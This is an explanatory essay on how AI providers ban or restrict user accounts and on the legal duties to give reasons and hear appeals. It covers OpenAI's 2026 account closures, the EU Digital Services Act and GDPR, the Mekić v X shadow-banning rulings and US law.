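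OpenAI marked the account suspension problem as resolved after 2 hours and 42 minutes. By then it had restored access and emailed the affected users about their accounts and subscriptions (Pulsetic, *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts*, 2026). Nobody had to win an individual appeal. Engineers can see a pattern when a fault suspends many accounts at once, but not when a filter misreads one person's project. OpenAI didn't publish the cause or the number of accounts affected.

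The closures that began around 7 November were much more contested. Users reported losing free API accounts, shared team accounts and Pro subscriptions that cost $200 a month. Most of those quoted in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) said they had received no email and learned of the closure when they tried to log in. One had used the account for five years. EconoTimes described the reports as unverified.

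OpenAI's support account replied that it couldn't handle appeals in a public forum because they involved information about specific accounts. It told users to follow the link in their notification email or, if they hadn't received one, to use the appeal form or contact the help centre. 每经网's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026) reports that the reply didn't explain the closures, and that by 8 November OpenAI had made no announcement and hadn't said how many accounts it had closed.

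Refusing to discuss accounts in public is reasonable because it protects users' privacy. But OpenAI could have published how many accounts it closed and the general reason without identifying anyone.

Many of the closures may have been justified. 第一财经's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026) lists the groups that users said were hardest hit, including accounts registered in bulk, subscriptions bought through cheaper countries, resold API credit and accounts suspected of distillation. It also mentions people who said they had followed the rules but lost their accounts because OpenAI had linked those accounts to banned ones. Outsiders can't check the claims about either group. 机器之心 noted that new usage policies, due to take effect on 20 November, would require intermediaries to get approval before providing access to OpenAI's models, but it labelled the connection to the closures as speculation.

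Several users said OpenAI rejected their appeals within minutes, according to *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026), an article on a VPN review site. A person can reject an obvious reseller in minutes, so speed alone doesn't prove that software made the decision. But a reviewer working that fast would have little time to investigate a claim that two accounts belonged to different people.

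### What the EU's Digital Services Act requires

The European Union made several parts of due process law through the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024. The DSA sets duties for online services that carry or store other people's information, and further duties for those that also make it public.

| Article | Who must comply | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | All intermediary services, which carry or store users' information | Explain restrictions in clear terms, including any use of algorithms and human review, and enforce them proportionately |
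| 17 | Hosting services, which store information at users' request | Give reasons for a restriction |
| 20 | Online platforms, which store users' information and spread it to the public | Accept free complaints for at least six months |
| 23 | Online platforms | Suspend users who frequently post plainly illegal content, after a warning |

Small companies are generally exempt from Articles 20 and 23.

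Under Article 17, a hosting service must tell the user which restriction it has imposed and for how long, the facts behind it, whether it used automation, which law or rule it relied on and why, and how to object. An explanation that said only "cyber abuse" would fall well short of this. The Act exempts deceptive high-volume commercial content, so a service doesn't have to write explanations for spam bots. It also has to give reasons only to users whose electronic contact details it knows.

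Article 20 requires platforms to reverse a decision when a complaint shows that it was wrong. Qualified staff must supervise the process, and platforms can't decide complaints by automated means alone.

Under Article 23, platforms deciding whether someone is a repeat offender must consider the number of violations, their share of everything the user posted, how serious they were and, where possible, the user's intention. Considering the share makes statistical sense, because three flags in three requests are much stronger evidence than three in 100. The same article lets platforms stop processing complaints from people who frequently send plainly unfounded ones, but only after a warning. This partly addresses the case of the operator with 5,000 automated appeals.

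It is unclear how much of this applies to a chatbot. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall within the Act but doesn't identify them. The report mentions acting against accounts and blocking illegal web addresses through an outside search company.

A conversation that a user publishes through a link looks much like a post on an online platform. A private chat is harder to classify. The provider stores the user's prompts and files, as a hosting service does, but the user mainly wants an answer, which comes from the model rather than the user. If private chats count as hosting, Article 17 would apply to bans based on prompts. Article 20 still would not apply, because the provider does not make private chats public.

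Article 17 is also limited to restrictions based on information the user provided. A ban for an illegal prompt would be covered if the chat counts as hosting. A ban for reselling access, living in an unsupported country or failing an identity check probably would not, because the provider objects to the user's conduct or status rather than their content. Some of the November closures could therefore fall outside the article even on a generous reading.

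### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not a chatbot is a hosting service. It covers any company that offers services to people in the EU and processes their personal data, which includes account records and scores.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when the person has explicitly consented or when a law allows it. In the first two cases, the company must at least let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

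A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's highest court made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no one to ask how the score was calculated, since the bank didn't know.

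The ruling fits closely if an AI provider buys a fraud score from another company and closes every account that scores above 90. The company that produces the score would then have duties under Article 22. The ruling fits less closely if the provider calculates the score itself, because the same company then scores the accounts and closes them. Even so, a reviewer who confirms 400 bans an hour has no more real influence on the outcome than the bank did.

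A banned user would also have to show that the ban affected them significantly. A freelancer who loses client work has a strong argument, but someone who used a free chatbot for recipes does not. An extra check that lasts a few seconds would almost certainly not count as a significant effect.

A company can't refuse to explain a score simply by calling it a trade secret. In February 2025 the same court ruled, in a case about the credit checker Dun & Bradstreet, that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles a company actually applied to their data. If the company thinks this would expose a secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. An AI provider that fears an explanation would teach abusers how to avoid detection could use the same route. It would be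 slow, but a judge could see the evidence without it being shown to the operator of an account farm.

The GDPR also gives banned users a right to a copy of their personal data, which should cover much of their chat history. A company has a month to respond, and longer for complex requests, so this may not help someone who needs the data within days.

### Mekić v X

The first court to apply these rules to a hidden restriction did so in a case about X, formerly Twitter. Danny Mekić, a Dutch entrepreneur and doctoral student, paid for a Premium subscription. In October 2023 he published a post accusing the European Commission of spreading misleading information. X then hid his account from search suggestions without telling him, a practice known as shadow banning.

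Three months later, in a letter of January 2024, X said it had temporarily restricted his account because of the post. After further investigation, it had decided that the post didn't break its rules and had lifted the restriction. X had therefore penalized Mekić for something he was allowed to do, and he could contest the penalty only because he had noticed it.

An X user sued the company in a small claims procedure in Amsterdam. He asked for $1.87 in damages, arguing that X had broken its agreement with him while his account was restricted. According to the case note *Shadowbanned on X*, X objected that the case was too complex for the procedure and worth more than the €5,000 limit, because the outcome could affect other cases. The court accepted the case anyway.

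On 5 July 2024 the District Court of Amsterdam ruled for Mekić. It found that X had breached the Digital Services Act (DSA) by failing to give proper reasons for the restriction (Article 17) and failing to offer users a single point of contact (Article 12) (Golunova, 2024, *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*). Under Article 12, that contact can't rely only on automated tools. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA’s first shadow banning case*, wrote that, to his knowledge, this was the first ruling on shadow banning under Article 17 and the first award of damages under the DSA.

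Mekić won a separate case under the GDPR, which may matter more for reputation scores. The court ordered X to explain the automated decision behind the restriction, including the factors it had considered. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, X also had to give him information about its "reputation scores", the labels on his account and Guano, an internal system that records every moderation action against a user. X faced a penalty of €4,000 for each day of non-compliance. It handed over some information in August 2024.

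A court in Ghent, Belgium, reached a similar result that year in a shadow-banning case against Meta. BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices* reports that the court found Meta had broken the GDPR by not disclosing that it made automated decisions, how they worked or what consequences they had.

Techdirt, an American technology blog, criticised the DSA ruling because it could effectively outlaw shadow banning, even against malicious users. In its view, Article 17 forces websites to explain their restrictions to trolls. The objection is fair when a restriction is correct, but X restricted Mekić wrongly, and he couldn't tell X about the mistake until he knew he had been restricted.

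The ruling would not clearly cover an AI provider that secretly rewrites prompts. Article 17 applies to limits on the visibility of a user's information, and a prompt has no audience to hide it from. The article also covers suspending a service "in whole or in part", which would give a lawyer a better chance. Sending every request from a flagged account to a weaker model, as OpenAI once did with GPT-5.3-Codex, arguably suspends part of what the user paid for. Rewording one prompt would be much harder to describe as a suspension. The user would also have to persuade the court that a private chat is a hosting service, and a Dutch district court's decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

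The GDPR offers a better route if the provider changes answers because of a score attached to the account, but the user would still have to show a significant effect. Mekić's contract claim may be the closest parallel. He had paid for a service and received less of it without being told, and a subscriber who selects one model and gets another has the same complaint. In every case the user first has to discover the change, and a worse answer is much harder to notice than a name missing from search results.

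### The United States

American users have far fewer legal rights against a provider that bans them. The Constitution's guarantee of due process limits governments, not private companies, and no general federal law requires an online service to give reasons or hear an appeal. A banned user must usually rely on the contract, which the company wrote, or on consumer protection law if the company has misled its customers. Section 230, a federal law, also protects services that restrict material in good faith because they consider it objectionable, although it is less clear how this applies to a chatbot's answers.

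In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws written for large social networks, not AI companies. Both laws required platforms to explain individual moderation decisions, and the Texas law also required an appeal process. One federal appeals court found that Florida's requirement of a "thorough rationale" probably violated the platforms' freedom of speech, because explaining millions of decisions would be too great a burden. Another upheld the Texas requirements. The Supreme Court set aside both judgments in 2024 and sent the cases back for a fuller analysis.

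The United States requires reasons for some private decisions. Since the 1970s, a lender that refuses someone credit has had to give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Like AI companies, lenders handle many applications and face fraudsters who want to know how to pass the next check. They still tell applicants that their income was too low or their credit history too short, without publishing their scoring formulas.
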